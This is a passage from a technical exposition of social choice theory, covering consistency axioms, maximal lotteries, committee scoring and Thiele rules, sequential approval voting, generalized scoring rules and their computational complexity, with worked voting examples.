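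f(x) ∩ f(y) ⊆ f(x + y).

Maximal lotteries satisfy it because margins add when groups merge. If a lottery's expected margin against every candidate is at least zero in each of two groups of voters, it is also at least zero in their union.

The union of two groups may also choose lotteries that the groups did not both choose. Suppose one group submits abc, bca and cab, and the other submits cba, acb and bac. In each group, the only maximal lottery gives every candidate probability 1/3. In the union, every pairwise contest is tied three to three, so every lottery is maximal, whereas full consistency would allow only the lottery that both groups chose.

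Such failures occur only when the merged electorate has several maximal lotteries. If it has just one, that must be the shared lottery, and the stronger axiom holds too. Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton proved in 1997 that an odd number of voters always produces a unique maximal lottery, so the stronger axiom can fail only when the merged electorate has an even number of voters. For example, when two candidates tie and both beat everyone else, any mixture of the two is maximal.

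Condorcet's principle becomes compatible with the weakened axiom because a group can choose a lottery without also choosing the candidates in it. When a rule chooses sets of candidates, the principle contradicts even this weak form, which requires only that candidates chosen by two separate groups are still chosen when the groups combine.

The second axiom, *composition-consistency*, concerns *clones*, which are candidates that every voter ranks next to one another. It requires that replacing a candidate with clones leave the other candidates' probabilities unchanged. The clones must divide the original candidate's probability in the proportions that the rule would give them if they ran alone. In the 15-voter example, suppose three clones replace c, and five voters rank them in each of the three orders of a cycle. Then a and b keep their probabilities, and each clone gets 1/11. If a majority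 instead prefers one clone to each of the other two, that clone gets the whole 3/11.

Brandl and colleagues prove that no rule for choice sets satisfies both axioms without producing ties too often. They also prove that maximal lotteries is the only rule for lotteries that satisfies both. This second result further assumes continuity, that any mixture of two chosen lotteries is itself chosen, that a lone voter choosing between two candidates gets the preferred one, and that every electorate has others arbitrarily close to it for which the rule chooses a single lottery.

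Neither population-consistency nor composition-consistency is enough alone. *Random dictatorship*, which picks a voter at random and elects that voter's favourite, is population-consistent because its probabilities are averages over voters. It violates composition-consistency. If one voter submits abb′ and another submits b′ba, it gives a and b′ a probability of 1/2 each. But b and b′ are clones, and each gets 1/2 in an election between the two, so each should get 1/4 here. Another rule cubes every margin before solving the same game. It is composition-consistent but not population-consistent, since the cube of a sum of margins is not generally the sum of their cubes. It violates population-consistency only when there are at least four candidates. With three, two cycles that produce the same lottery have proportional margins, so combining them leaves the lottery unchanged.

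The original theorem describes electorates by fractions of voters. In 2026, Brandl and Brandt proved it for whole numbers of voters, using a weaker continuity condition and allowing irrational probabilities. They replace the assumption about nearby electorates with the requirement that, whenever several lotteries are chosen, some voter can be added so that only one is chosen. For maximal lotteries, adding any voter has this effect, because several lotteries can be maximal only when the number of voters is even.

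Their version needs an unlimited supply of possible candidates, even though each election has finitely many. If only four candidates could ever exist, another rule would satisfy all the conditions and sometimes omit some of the maximal lotteries. With five, there is also a rule that satisfies the conditions but sometimes adds non-maximal lotteries. Brandl and Brandt leave open whether the theorem still holds without homogeneity.

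## Committees: total scores and seat-by-seat choice

Filling a board or parliament, or drawing up a shortlist, means choosing several candidates. A *committee rule* takes a profile and a number of seats k and returns one or more committees of k candidates, with more than one indicating a tie. The consistency axiom extends to committees as it did to rankings and lotteries. If at least one committee wins in both of two separate groups of voters, the combined group must elect exactly the committees that win in both.

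The consistency axiom applies to whole committees, so a candidate can win a seat in each of two groups and lose it when the groups are combined. Suppose there are two seats and the candidates with the most approvals win. In one group, ten voters approve only b, three approve only a and two approve only c, so {a, b} wins. In another, ten approve only c, three approve only a and two approve only b, so {a, c} wins. Candidate a wins a seat in both groups, but in the union b and c have 12 approvals each and a has 6, so {b, c} wins. The axiom allows this because the two groups have no winning committee in common.

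Scoring rules extend easily to committees, since a ballot can give points to a whole committee and the totals still add when groups of voters merge. The converse is harder to prove because neutrality between candidates is a weak condition here, as it was for rankings. Renaming the candidates can turn {a, b} into any other committee of two, but it cannot turn the overlapping committees {a, b} and {a, c} into the disjoint committees {a, b} and {c, d}. So neither Young's theorem nor Myerson's applies directly.

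### Ranked ballots

Piotr Skowron, Piotr Faliszewski and Arkadii Slinko solved this problem for ranked ballots in *Axiomatic Characterization of Committee Scoring Rules*. They define a committee's position on a ballot as the set of ranks that its members hold. A *committee scoring rule* gives points to each such set and ranks the committees by their totals. With four candidates and two seats, there are six possible positions. These are the points under four well-known rules:

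| Ranks of the two members | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 2, 4 | 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single non-transferable vote | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bloc voting | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Borda's count for committees | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Chamberlin–Courant rule | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The first three rules add up points that each member earns separately. The Chamberlin–Courant rule counts only the Borda points each voter gives their favourite committee member, so a voter's second choice adds nothing to that voter's score if their first choice is also on the committee. If three voters submit abcd and two submit dcba, bloc voting elects {a, b} with 6 points, while the Chamberlin–Courant rule elects {a, d} with 15.

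The theorem covers rules that rank all committees of a given size, with ties allowed. Such a rule is a committee scoring rule if and only if it is symmetric and satisfies three axioms about any two committees C and D:

- **consistency**, in Smith's form for pairs: if two groups both rank C at least as high as D, so does their union, and strictly higher if either group did;
- **continuity:** enough copies of a group that ranks C strictly above D outweigh any other electorate;
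- **committee dominance:** if, on every ballot, C's best member ranks at least as high as D's best member, C's second-best at least as high as D's second-best, and so on, then C ranks at least as high as D.

Committee dominance corresponds to the requirement, absent from Young's theorem, that points never increase from first place to last. Dominance does not order every pair of committee positions. A committee whose members a voter ranks first and fourth has a better best member than one whose members are ranked second and third, but a worse second member, so a rule may favour either.

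The proof starts from the theorem about comparisons that may form cycles. Skowron and colleagues prove that this theorem also holds for committees, with points for each pair of committee positions. They then use induction, starting from Young's theorem, to show that one table of points for single positions is enough if the comparisons never form a cycle and satisfy dominance.

### Approval ballots

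*Consistent Approval-Based Multi-Winner Rules* (Lackner and Skowron, 2017) uses this result to prove a similar theorem for approval ballots. Under a *counting rule*, a ballot gives a committee f(x, y) points, where x is the number of committee members the voter approves, y is the number of candidates on the ballot, and f never decreases as x grows. Counting rules are exactly the rules for ranking committees that satisfy symmetry, consistency, continuity and *weak efficiency*, which requires committee C to rank at least as high as committee D if no voter approves any member of D outside C.

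If the points depend only on x, the rule is a *Thiele method*, named after Thorvald Thiele, a Danish scholar who proposed the family in 1895. *Proportional approval voting* is the Thiele method in which a voter with x approved members on the committee gives it

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/x points.

Approval voting for committees gives x points instead, and the approval version of the Chamberlin–Courant rule gives 1 point if x is at least 1. Lackner and Skowron compare the three in an election with 100 voters and three seats, in which 66 voters approve {a, b, c}, 33 approve only d and one approves only e. Three of the possible committees have these scores, with the winner's in bold:

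| | {a, b, c} | {a, b, d} | {a, d, e} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | **198** | 165 | 100 |
| Proportional approval voting | 121 | **132** | 100 |
| Chamberlin–Courant rule | 66 | 99 | **100** |

Approval voting elects the candidates with the most approvals, the Chamberlin–Courant rule gives every voter a representative, and proportional approval voting gives two of the three seats to a group of about two thirds of the voters.

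The fractions 1/2, 1/3 and so on come from the D'Hondt method, which many countries use to divide parliamentary seats among parties. It awards seats one at a time, dividing each party's votes by one more than the number of seats it already has and giving the next seat to the party with the highest result. Parties with 9, 21, 28 and 42 votes get 1, 2, 3 and 4 of ten seats. Lackner and Skowron proved that proportional approval voting is the only counting rule that agrees with this method whenever every voter approves exactly the candidates of one party.

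To see why, suppose there are x seats, x voters approve all of a large party's candidates, and one voter approves only an independent. After the party has won x − 1 seats, its ratio is x/x = 1, the same as the independent's, so the last seat is a tie. The committee with x party members and the committee with x − 1 party members and the independent must therefore have equal scores. If a ballot with no approved members gives 0 points and the independent's voter gives 1 point for the independent, then

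x · f(x) = x · f(x − 1) + 1, so f(x) = f(x − 1) + 1/x.

The equation is the same however many candidates the party puts up, so the length of the ballot cannot matter either.

### Rules that return only the winners

Most committee rules return the winning committees without ranking the losers. In 2021, Lackner and Skowron published a version of their theorem for such rules, but Dong and Lederer (2024), in *Refined Characterizations of Approval-Based Committee Scoring Rules*, found a gap in the proof. The proof reconstructs a ranking of all committees from the winners, but does not show that the reconstructed comparisons are free of cycles. The gap is serious because the pairwise comparisons in Myerson's pinwheel form a cycle even though every election has a winner.

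Dong and Lederer prove theorems for two classes of rules. The theorems for both classes assume anonymity, neutrality, consistency for sets of winning committees, and continuity in Myerson's form, which also covers ties.

- Adding *independence of losers* leaves exactly the Thiele methods. This axiom requires that a winning committee still win if some voters withdraw their approval from candidates outside it.
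- Adding weak efficiency and *choice set convexity* leaves exactly the rules that give each approved candidate an amount depending only on the length of the ballot, and elect the candidates with the highest totals. Choice set convexity requires that if two committees win, so does every committee of the same size that keeps their common members and fills the other seats from either.

Satisfaction approval voting, which splits one point equally among the candidates on a ballot, violates independence of losers. With one seat and the ballots {a}, {b, c} and {b, c}, all three candidates tie. If one voter then drops c, b has 1.5 points and a loses, although nobody has changed their mind about a. Proportional approval voting violates choice set convexity. With two seats, one ballot for {a, b} and one for {c, d}, both {a, c} and {b, d} win with 2 points, but {a, b} has only 1.5.

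The proof for Thiele methods separates the profiles that elect one committee from those that elect another, as Myerson does for single winners. If the two committees differ in one member, neutrality and independence of losers restrict the dividing surface enough to determine the points. If they differ in more than one, the proof changes one committee into the other by exchanging one member at a time, and shows that the balance between the two original committees is a positive multiple of the sum of the balances for the individual exchanges.

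Every scoring rule that researchers have studied for approval ballots belongs to at least one of the two classes. If at least two candidates are not elected, the only rules in both classes are approval voting and the rule that always ties every committee. No one has yet characterized all the scoring rules that return only winning committees.

### Filling one seat at a time

Thiele also suggested a simpler procedure, *sequential proportional approval voting*, which starts with an empty committee and gives each seat in turn to the candidate who adds most to the proportional approval score. A ballot that approves x members already on the committee therefore counts 1/(x + 1) for each further candidate it approves. Nobody loses a seat when the committee grows, which is useful for a shortlist whose length may change.

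*Characterizations of Sequential Valuation Rules*, by Dong and Lederer, studies rules with this property. Write f(A, k) for the set of winning committees of size k in profile A. For k = 0, the only committee is the empty one. The rule f is *committee monotone* if

1. every winning committee of size k contains a winning committee of size k − 1, and
2. every winning committee of size k − 1 is part of a winning committee of size k.

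A *generator function* g takes a profile A and a committee W and returns a set g(A, W) of candidates outside W, who are the candidates that may join W. The set may be empty. The function g generates f if g(A, W) is nonempty whenever W wins and there are candidates left, and if, for every k of at least 1,

f(A, k) = the set of all committees W ∪ {x} with W in f(A, k − 1) and x in g(A, W).

A rule is committee monotone if and only if some generator function generates it. The "if" direction follows from the definition. If g generates f, every winning committee of size k has the form W ∪ {x} with W winning, so it contains a winning committee of size k − 1. For every winning W, g(A, W) contains at least one candidate, so W is part of a winning committee one seat larger.

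For the other direction, suppose f is committee monotone. If W wins in A, let g(A, W) contain every candidate x outside W for whom W ∪ {x} also wins. If W does not win, let g(A, W) be empty. The second condition ensures that g(A, W) is nonempty for every winning W other than the full set of candidates. Adding a candidate in g(A, W) to a winning W produces a winning committee. Conversely, by the first condition, any winning committee of size k contains a winning W of size k − 1, and its remaining member is in g(A, W). So the formula gives f(A, k) from f(A, k − 1), and starting from the empty committee it gives f at every size.

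The generator built in this proof is just a list of f's own outcomes, so we can infer little about how simple f is unless we put conditions on g.

### Consistent generators

A generator function g is *consistent* if, for any committee W and any profiles A and B of separate groups,

g(A + B, W) = g(A, W) ∩ g(B, W)

whenever the overlap on the right and the set on the left are both nonempty. In other words, if both groups would let some of the same candidates join W, the union lets exactly those candidates join. The condition on the left-hand side is necessary because g may return nothing for a committee that does not win. A rule is *consistently committee monotone* if a consistent generator function generates it.

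Some committee monotone rules have no consistent generator. One is the reverse version of proportional approval voting, which starts with every candidate seated and repeatedly removes the one whose loss lowers the score least. Suppose five voters approve {a, b}, five approve {b, c}, four approve only a and three approve only c. The best pair is {a, c} with 17 points, against 16.5 for {a, b}, so the rule removes b first. It then removes c, who has 8 approvals against 9 for a, and a wins the single remaining seat. In a second group, one voter approves only a and one approves only b, so the rule removes c and then ties a and b. Because a wins in the first group and ties in the second, a consistent generator would have to give the seat to a alone when the groups are combined. But the best pair in the combined group is {a, b}, with 18.5 points against 18 for {a, c}, and b then wins the seat with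 11 approvals against 10 for a.

The main theorem in *Characterizations of Sequential Valuation Rules* covers rules for approval ballots that satisfy anonymity, neutrality, continuity and *non-imposition* (every committee is the sole winner in some profile). Such a rule is consistently committee monotone if and only if it is a *step-dependent sequential scoring rule*. Under these scoring rules, each ballot gives a committee h(x, y, z) points, where x is the number of committee members the ballot approves, y is the size of the committee and z is the number of candidates the ballot approves. Seats are filled one at a time, each by the candidate who gives the enlarged committee the highest total.

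Once W is fixed, rules of this kind compare candidates by total score, so their generators are consistent for the same reason that scoring rules are. The proof of the converse has three stages.

1. **Making g defined everywhere.** For any committee W, the axioms provide a profile that elects W's members one after another, with no ties, and then ties all the remaining candidates for the next seat. Adding enough copies of this profile to any profile A makes W win, so we can see who would join it. If W already won in A, consistency ensures that the extra voters change nothing, because they tie everyone who could join.
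2. **Finding weights for one W.** Choosing the next member is now a single-winner election among the candidates outside W. We sort the ballots by their length and by how many members of W they approve. Dong and Lederer show that only each candidate's number of approvals from each sort of ballot matters. Young's method then gives a weight for each sort of ballot.
3. **Joining the weights.** By neutrality, the same weights work for all committees of the same size. Each weight is the gain from having one more approved member, so adding up the weights gives the table h.

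Two further axioms narrow the class to the *sequential Thiele rules*, whose points depend only on x. Independence of losers removes the dependence on ballot length, and *committee separability* removes the dependence on committee size. Committee separability applies when two groups of voters approve no candidate in common but together approve every candidate. It requires that the members a winning committee draws from each group's candidates are themselves a winning committee of that size for that group.

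The second axiom excludes, for example, a rule that counts every approval in full for the second seat, but for the third seat counts only voters who have no approved member yet. Suppose six voters approve {a, b}, one approves only a and four approve only c. With two seats, they elect {a, b}. If eight voters who approve only d join them and there are three seats, d wins the first seat and a the second. For the third, b's voters all have an approved member already, while c has four voters who don't, so the committee is {a, c, d}. The original eleven voters' candidates on this committee are a and c, but those voters elect {a, b} by themselves.

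When there are at least three candidates, sequential proportional approval voting is the only sequential Thiele rule that meets the following proportionality condition. Suppose there are k seats, n voters all approve the same set of at least k candidates, and n′ voters approve only one other candidate. That candidate must win a seat if n′ is more than n/k and must not win one if n′ is less.

### Two groups that agree on the committee

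A consistent generator does not guarantee a consistent rule. Take the first group from the last example as profile A, with six ballots for {a, b}, one for {a} and four for {c}. Let profile B have six ballots for {b, c}, one for {c} and four for {a}. Sequential proportional approval voting fills two seats as follows:

| | Approvals of a, b, c | First seat | Scores for the second seat | Winning committees |
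|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 6, 4 | a | b 3, c 4 | {a, c} |
| B | 4, 6, 7 | c | a 4, b 3 | {a, c} |
| A + B | 11, 12, 11 | b | a 8, c 8 | {a, b} and {b, c} |

Both groups elect {a, c} and nothing else, but the union does not elect it at all.

The generator is still consistent. For the first seat, g(A, ∅) = {a} and g(B, ∅) = {c}. These sets are disjoint, so the axiom places no restriction on the union, which chooses b. If a held the first seat, both groups would add c next, so consistency would require the union to add c too, which it would do by 11 points to 9. But the union starts with b, so it never reaches {a}.

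The two groups elect the same committee but fill its seats in opposite orders, much as two groups can elect the same instant-runoff winner after eliminating candidates in different orders. A consistent generator does preserve agreement between groups that fill the seats in the same order. Suppose A has a single winning committee at every size up to k, and B could choose the same members in the same order, perhaps after breaking ties. Then A + B also elects exactly those committees.

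On these ballots, proportional approval voting with total scores instead elects {a, c} in both groups and in their union. This committee has 11 points in each group and 22 in the union, where {a, b} and {b, c} have 20 each. But the rule is not committee monotone, because the union elects b when there is one seat and leaves b out when there are two.

Dong and Lederer point out that sequential Thiele rules satisfy every axiom in their theorem about Thiele methods except consistency, and that Thiele methods satisfy every condition in the theorem about sequential rules except consistent committee monotonicity. Approval voting, which is a Thiele method, satisfies both properties. Dong and Lederer mention a 2016 result by Svante Janson that it is the only Thiele method satisfying committee monotonicity.

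*Characterizations of Sequential Valuation Rules* comments that it is not clear why rules that maximize a total score should be preferred to their sequential versions. The example gives one reason to prefer them for an assembly of fixed size. Each of the 22 voters approves at least one member of {a, c}, whereas {a, b} and {b, c} each include nobody approved by five of the voters. For a shortlist that may need another name later, the sequential rule's guarantee is more useful.

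### The cost of finding a winner

With 100 candidates and ten seats, there are about 17 trillion possible committees. A sequential rule has to calculate only 955 scores: 100 for the first seat, 99 for the second, and so on down to 91 for the tenth.

Finding the committee with the highest total score may not require checking every committee, but no known method is fast in all cases. Lassota and Sornat (2026), in *Algorithms for Structured Elections under Thiele Voting Rules*, report that finding a winning committee is NP-hard for every Thiele method except approval voting. A method whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the election would therefore also solve a large class of problems for which most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

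For proportional approval voting and the Chamberlin–Courant rule, the problem is hard even if every voter approves exactly two candidates and every candidate has exactly three approvals. We can draw such an election as a network, with a point for each candidate and a line for each voter, joining the two candidates that the voter approves. Under proportional approval voting, a committee of k candidates then scores

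3k − ½ × (the number of lines that join two of its members).

The committee's score reaches 3k only if no two members are joined. Finding the best committee therefore tells us whether the network contains k points with no line between any two, which is a standard NP-hard problem. Janeczko and Faliszewski (2023) use the same idea for networks in general in *Ties in Multiwinner Approval Voting*, adding voters who each approve one candidate until all candidates have the same number of approvals.

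The highest-scoring committee is hard to find when a committee's score depends on how its members' supporters overlap. Where the score is the sum of the members' own scores, as under approval voting, satisfaction approval voting, bloc voting and Borda's count for committees, we can choose the k candidates with the highest scores. For most other committee scoring rules for ranked ballots, finding a winning committee is NP-hard.

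Some restrictions on the ballots make the problem easy. Lassota and Sornat give a polynomial-time method for all Thiele methods when no candidate has more than two approvals, so the limit of three in the hard case cannot be lowered. The problem is also easy if the candidates can be lined up so that every voter approves an unbroken stretch of the line. If instead the voters can be lined up so that every candidate's supporters form an unbroken stretch, it is unknown whether the problem is easy for proportional approval voting.

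Sequential rules also approximate the highest-scoring committee. If each further approved member adds no more to a voter's score than the one before, the sequential committee gets at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible score. In the union of profiles A and B, it gets 20 of a possible 22 points.

But a sequential rule is easy to compute only if one winning committee is enough. The theorems concern rules that return every tied committee, and a tie for an early seat can lead to different committees later. Janeczko and Faliszewski proved that for the sequential version of any Thiele method of this kind except approval voting, deciding whether there is only one winning committee is coNP-complete, so it is as hard as the NP-hard problems above. The computation is manageable when there are few seats. Ties were quite frequent in their experiments with elections of moderate size.

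Adding processors is also unlikely to speed up sequential rules much, because the choice for each seat depends on the earlier choices. *On the Parallelizability of Approval-Based Committee Rules* (2025) proves that finding the winning committee is "inherently sequential" for a class of these rules that includes sequential proportional approval voting, even when there are no ties.

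## Rules that are consistent only in parts

Sequential proportional approval voting chooses each next member consistently, but the rule as a whole is not consistent. Two weaker versions of the axiom apply a similar idea to single-winner elections. Donald Saari's version applies only when two groups have identical outcomes. Lirong Xia and Vincent Conitzer's version sorts profiles into finitely many classes and requires consistency only within each class. Rules that satisfy either version can still be computed from totals, but Xia and Conitzer's version allows far more rules than Young's theorem does.

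### Groups with identical choice sets

Saari's *weak consistency* requires f(x + y) = B whenever f(x) = f(y) = B. It does not restrict the combined outcome when one group elects {a} and the other elects {a, b}. Merlin explains that Young's axiom is stronger than necessary if we only want the electorates that share an outcome to form a convex set.

Together with anonymity and neutrality, Merlin reports, weak consistency characterizes the *scoring rules with thresholds*. These rules also add up points, but an alternative can win without the highest total. One of them elects every alternative with more than the average Borda score. (If all the scores are equal, everyone wins.) Five voters are enough to show that it violates full consistency:

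| | Borda totals of a, b, c | Average | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1: abc, acb | 4, 1, 1 | 2 | a |
| Group 2: abc, bac, bac | 4, 5, 0 | 3 | a, b |
| Both together | 8, 6, 1 | 5 | a, b |

Consistency requires a to win alone, since b lost in group 1. But b was only one point below the average in group 1 and two points above it in group 2, so it is above the average in the union and wins too. The rule violates only the half of the axiom that, when the groups share a winner, excludes any alternative that lost in either group. An alternative above the average in both groups is also above it in the union, so shared winners still win. If the two groups have the same choice set, the losers are at or below the average in both groups and therefore in the union, as weak consistency requires.

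A threshold can also let a balanced group of voters change the result. Suppose an alternative wins alone if it has more than two thirds of the first places, and otherwise all alternatives win. This rule is weakly consistent. With seven abc ballots and three bca ballots, a wins alone. If six more voters join, one with each possible ranking, a has only nine of the 16 first places, and all three alternatives win. Under full consistency and neutrality, those six voters could not change the result.

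Merlin also places in this class a rule that removes an alternative only if another gets 10% more first places, but with three alternatives this rule violates weak consistency. Suppose a, b and c have 21, 20 and 19 first places in one group. The rule removes c, because 21 is more than 10% above 19, and elects {a, b}. In a second group with 20, 21 and 19, it elects {a, b} again. The combined totals are 41, 41 and 38, so c is within 10% of the leaders and wins too. This happens because c lost to a different rival in each group. A threshold set at the average avoids the problem because it is the same for every alternative, and the averages of two groups add up to the average of the merged group.

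### Finitely many classes

*Finite Local Consistency Characterizes Generalized Scoring Rules* (Xia and Conitzer, 2009) studies rules that always return one winner and break ties in a fixed way. For such rules, weak and full consistency both mean that if two groups each elect *a*, their union must elect *a*.

A rule is *finitely locally consistent* if we can sort all profiles into finitely many classes such that, whenever two profiles in the same class elect the same alternative, their union is also in that class and elects that alternative. The rule's *degree of consistency* is the smallest number of classes that works. Scoring rules have degree 1.

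If the definition allowed infinitely many classes, every homogeneous rule would qualify, because we could put each profile in a class with only the profiles that have the same proportions of ballots. Conversely, finite local consistency implies homogeneity, since a profile and its copy are in the same class and elect the same alternative.

This excludes *Dodgson's rule*, which elects the alternative that needs the fewest swaps of neighbours on ballots to become the Condorcet winner. Suppose a beats b by two votes and ties with its three other rivals, b beats those three easily, and the necessary swaps between neighbours are available. Then a needs three swaps, one for each tie, and b needs two, so b wins. If we copy every voter three times, a still needs one swap per tie, but b trails a by six votes and needs four swaps, so a wins. Koutecký, Melissinos and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous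 Computational Social Choice*, note that Young called such a change of winner an "absurdity".

### Generalized scoring rules

A *generalized scoring rule* uses a function s to give each ballot a list of k numbers, and adds up these lists over all voters. A second function g then chooses the winner using only the order of the k totals, including any ties. In an ordinary scoring rule, each alternative has one total, and g picks the alternative with the highest total. In general, a total need not belong to any one alternative.

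Xia and Conitzer's theorem covers rules that, for a fixed number m of alternatives, take strict rankings from any finite number of voters and return one winner. Among these rules, the generalized scoring rules are exactly those that satisfy anonymity and finite local consistency. The theorem does not require neutrality or continuity.

One direction is easy to prove. Two profiles belong to the same class if their k totals are in the same order. If one total is larger than another in both profiles, it is also larger in their union, and totals that are equal in both remain equal. The union therefore has the same order and the same winner. The number of classes is finite because k totals have finitely many possible orders (13 for three totals, counting ties).

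The proof of the converse uses Young's geometric argument. Within one class, the profiles that elect a given alternative form a convex cone over the rational numbers. A hyperplane separates any two of these cones, except perhaps at points on the hyperplane itself. For those points we repeat the argument with at least one dimension fewer, which takes at most m! hyperplanes for each pair of cones.

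Each surface then supplies one of the k numbers on a ballot, chosen so that the total is positive on one side of the surface, negative on the other and zero on it. One further number is always zero, so comparing any total with it gives that total's sign. The signs identify the cone, and g returns its winner. (Xia and Conitzer also give an upper bound on k, but the printed formula is too small. For a rule with one class, it allows only one total, which can produce only a rule with a constant winner.)

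### Maximin and instant-runoff voting

Condorcet methods and instant-runoff voting violate full consistency, but many of them are generalized scoring rules. For maximin with three alternatives, we can construct the two functions as follows.

1. Use six totals, one for each ordered pair. The total ab is the number of voters who rank a above b. An abc ballot adds 1 to ab, ac and bc, and 0 to ba, ca and cb.
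2. For each alternative, find its worst result, which is the smaller of its two totals. For a, this is the smaller of ab and ac.
3. Elect the alternative whose worst result is largest, and break ties alphabetically.

Steps 2 and 3 only compare totals, so they define a function g of the required kind. In the nine-voter election that showed the conflict between Condorcet's principle and consistency, the totals are:

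| | ab | ba | ac | ca | bc | cb | Worst results of a, b, c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2, 1, 0 | a |
| Group 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2, 2, 2 | a, by the tie-break |
| Both together | 4 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4, 5, 2 | b |

The reversal is possible because the two groups are in different classes. In group 1, b does worst against a, and in group 2, against c. If b did worst against the same rival in both groups, its worst result in the union would be the sum of its two worst results. The worst result of a in the union is at least the sum of its own two, so b could not overtake a. The rule is therefore consistent within each class if profiles are sorted by the rival against which each losing alternative does worst. With three alternatives, each of the two losers has two possible rivals, which makes four classes.

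Instant-runoff voting with three alternatives needs nine totals: the three first-place counts and the same six head-to-head counts. An abc ballot adds 1 to a's first-place count and to the head-to-head counts ab, ac and bc. The function g drops the alternative with the fewest first places, then compares the two head-to-head counts for the remaining pair.

Two classes are enough here because, for a given winner, only the order in which the two losers drop out matters. The two groups in the earlier 13-voter example are in different classes. Xia and Conitzer prove that the degree of instant-runoff voting is exactly (m − 1)!, the number of orders in which the losers can drop out.

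For ten alternatives, this is 362,880. Their bounds put the degree of maximin between about 40 million and 387 million. They suggest that a rule with a lower degree is more consistent. But the degree counts the classes a rule needs, not how often groups from different classes produce a reversal, so a rule with a high degree may rarely violate consistency.

### How little the representation requires

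Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012) describe the same family geometrically in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*. A *hyperplane rule* divides the space of ballot shares with finitely many flat surfaces and assigns a winner to each piece, including the pieces that lie on the surfaces. The hyperplane rules are exactly the generalized scoring rules. The paper's examples include every scoring rule, instant-runoff voting, Copeland's method, maximin and the winner under Kemeny's rule. *Distance rationalization of anonymous and homogeneous voting rules* (2016) states that most rules social choice theorists have studied belong to the family.

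Under Young's axioms, the electorates in which an alternative wins form one convex set. Here they can form any collection of pieces scattered across the space. For example, one rule for three alternatives elects the one with the second-highest number of first places and breaks ties alphabetically. It uses the same three totals as plurality voting, but g picks the middle one instead of the highest. If a, b and c have 3, 2 and 1 first places, b wins. If two more voters join and rank b first, b has the most first places and a wins. An alternative that every voter ranks first also loses.

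Three first-place counts can be in 13 different orders, including ties, and the function g may assign any of three winners to each order, which gives 3¹³ = 1,594,323 rules. Plurality voting, its reverse and the rule under which everyone always wins are the only symmetric and consistent rules for choice sets that depend on first places alone. Full consistency fixes how the totals determine the winner, but finite local consistency leaves this almost entirely open, so knowing that a rule is a generalized scoring rule gives almost no reason to think it is fair.

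The representation is still useful for counting votes. Precincts can add up their ballots' numbers and report only the totals. With ten alternatives, maximin needs 90 totals. Instant-runoff voting needs 5,110, because it counts each alternative's first places within every possible set of two or more remaining alternatives. Both are far fewer than the 3,628,800 possible rankings. Xia and Conitzer add that officials can stop collecting ballots once the remaining ones cannot change any comparison that affects the result.

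It also supports general results about the power of small groups. Xia and Conitzer introduced these rules in *Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability* (2008), where they showed that, under certain assumptions, a group much smaller than √n can rarely change the outcome of an election with n voters. Mossel and colleagues studied groups of c√n voters. They assumed that voters choose their rankings independently from the same distribution, that every ranking has a positive probability, and that each alternative's chance of winning stays above some fixed positive level as n grows. Under these assumptions, for every generalized scoring rule, the probability that some group of this size can change the winner rises smoothly from 0 towards 1 as c increases.

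The simplest case is a majority vote between two alternatives in which 10,000 voters each choose at random. The typical lead is about √10,000 = 100 votes. If ten voters switch from the leader to the other alternative, the lead falls by 20, enough to reverse the result in about 16% of elections. If a hundred switch, it falls by 200, enough in about 95%. For other rules in the family, a small group can change the winner only if the ballot shares are close to one of the surfaces. The chance of being close to any one surface is small, and there are finitely many surfaces, so the chance of being close to at least one is also small.

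The argument works only if the number of surfaces is finite. Mossel and colleagues give an anonymous rule that shows what can happen otherwise. Number the three alternatives 1, 2 and 3, add up the numbers of all the voters' favourites, and elect the alternative whose number leaves the same remainder when divided by three. Any single voter can then elect any alternative by changing their vote, however large the electorate. The rule is not homogeneous, since one vote for alternative 1 elects 1 and two such votes elect 2, so it is not a generalized scoring rule. The other half of the result holds even without a generator. Under any anonymous rule that meets their assumptions, a group of c√n voters can almost always elect any alternative if c is large enough.

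These results apply both to plurality voting and to the rule that elects the alternative with the second-highest number of first places, so they give no reason to prefer either. They also depend on elections being close. If each of 10,000 voters instead favours a over b with a probability of 60%, a typically leads by about 2,000 votes, and a hundred voters have almost no chance of changing the result. *The Impact of a Coalition* (Xia, 2022) relaxes the assumptions about voters by letting an adversary choose the worst distribution of votes and then alter a share of the ballots. It gives bounds for groups of any size.

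## What a scoring representation guarantees and what it does not

A generalized scoring rule may turn its totals into a winner in almost any way, so the totals alone guarantee little. If the alternative with the highest total must win, as in Young's and Myerson's theorems, several useful properties follow, but some that people expect do not.

### A ranking of all the alternatives

Young's axioms concern only winners, but Young remarked that a rule satisfying them also ranks all the alternatives, because the point totals rank the losers too. This ranking does not depend on which table of points we choose, since tables for the same rule can differ only by a change of scale or a shift, and neither affects the order.

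We can even find the order of two losers by looking only at who wins elections. Suppose a and b both lose under a simple scoring rule. If we add enough copies of a group of voters in which a and b tie and everyone else loses, whichever of the two had the higher total at the start will win, because each copy adds the same amount to a and b and less to everyone else. Under plurality voting, for example, suppose c has five votes, a has three and b has two. Five more votes each for a and b bring a to eight and b to seven, so a wins.

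### Groups that tie

Under consistency, adding a group of voters among whom all candidates tie never changes the winners. If the rule uses a table of points, adding such a group also leaves the ranking of the losers unchanged, because it adds the same amount to every candidate's total.

Under a scoring rule, a voter whose ballot gives two alternatives equal points cannot affect which of them is ahead, even if that ballot helps or hurts others. Rules that don't add up points can lack this property. Macé (2015), in *Voting with Evaluations*, gives an example with majority judgment, which elects the candidate with the highest median grade. In it, a voter who grades a and b equally decides which of them wins. One voter grades a Good and b Very Good, and another grades a Poor and b Very Poor. If a third voter grades both Excellent, the medians are Good for a and Very Good for b, so b wins. If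 the third voter rejects both, the medians are Poor for a and Very Poor for b, so a wins.

### Joining an election

Scoring rules avoid the no-show paradox if their points never increase from first place to last. Adding a ballot then cannot reduce an alternative's lead over another that the voter ranks lower, so if the ballot changes the winner from w to v, the voter must prefer v to w.

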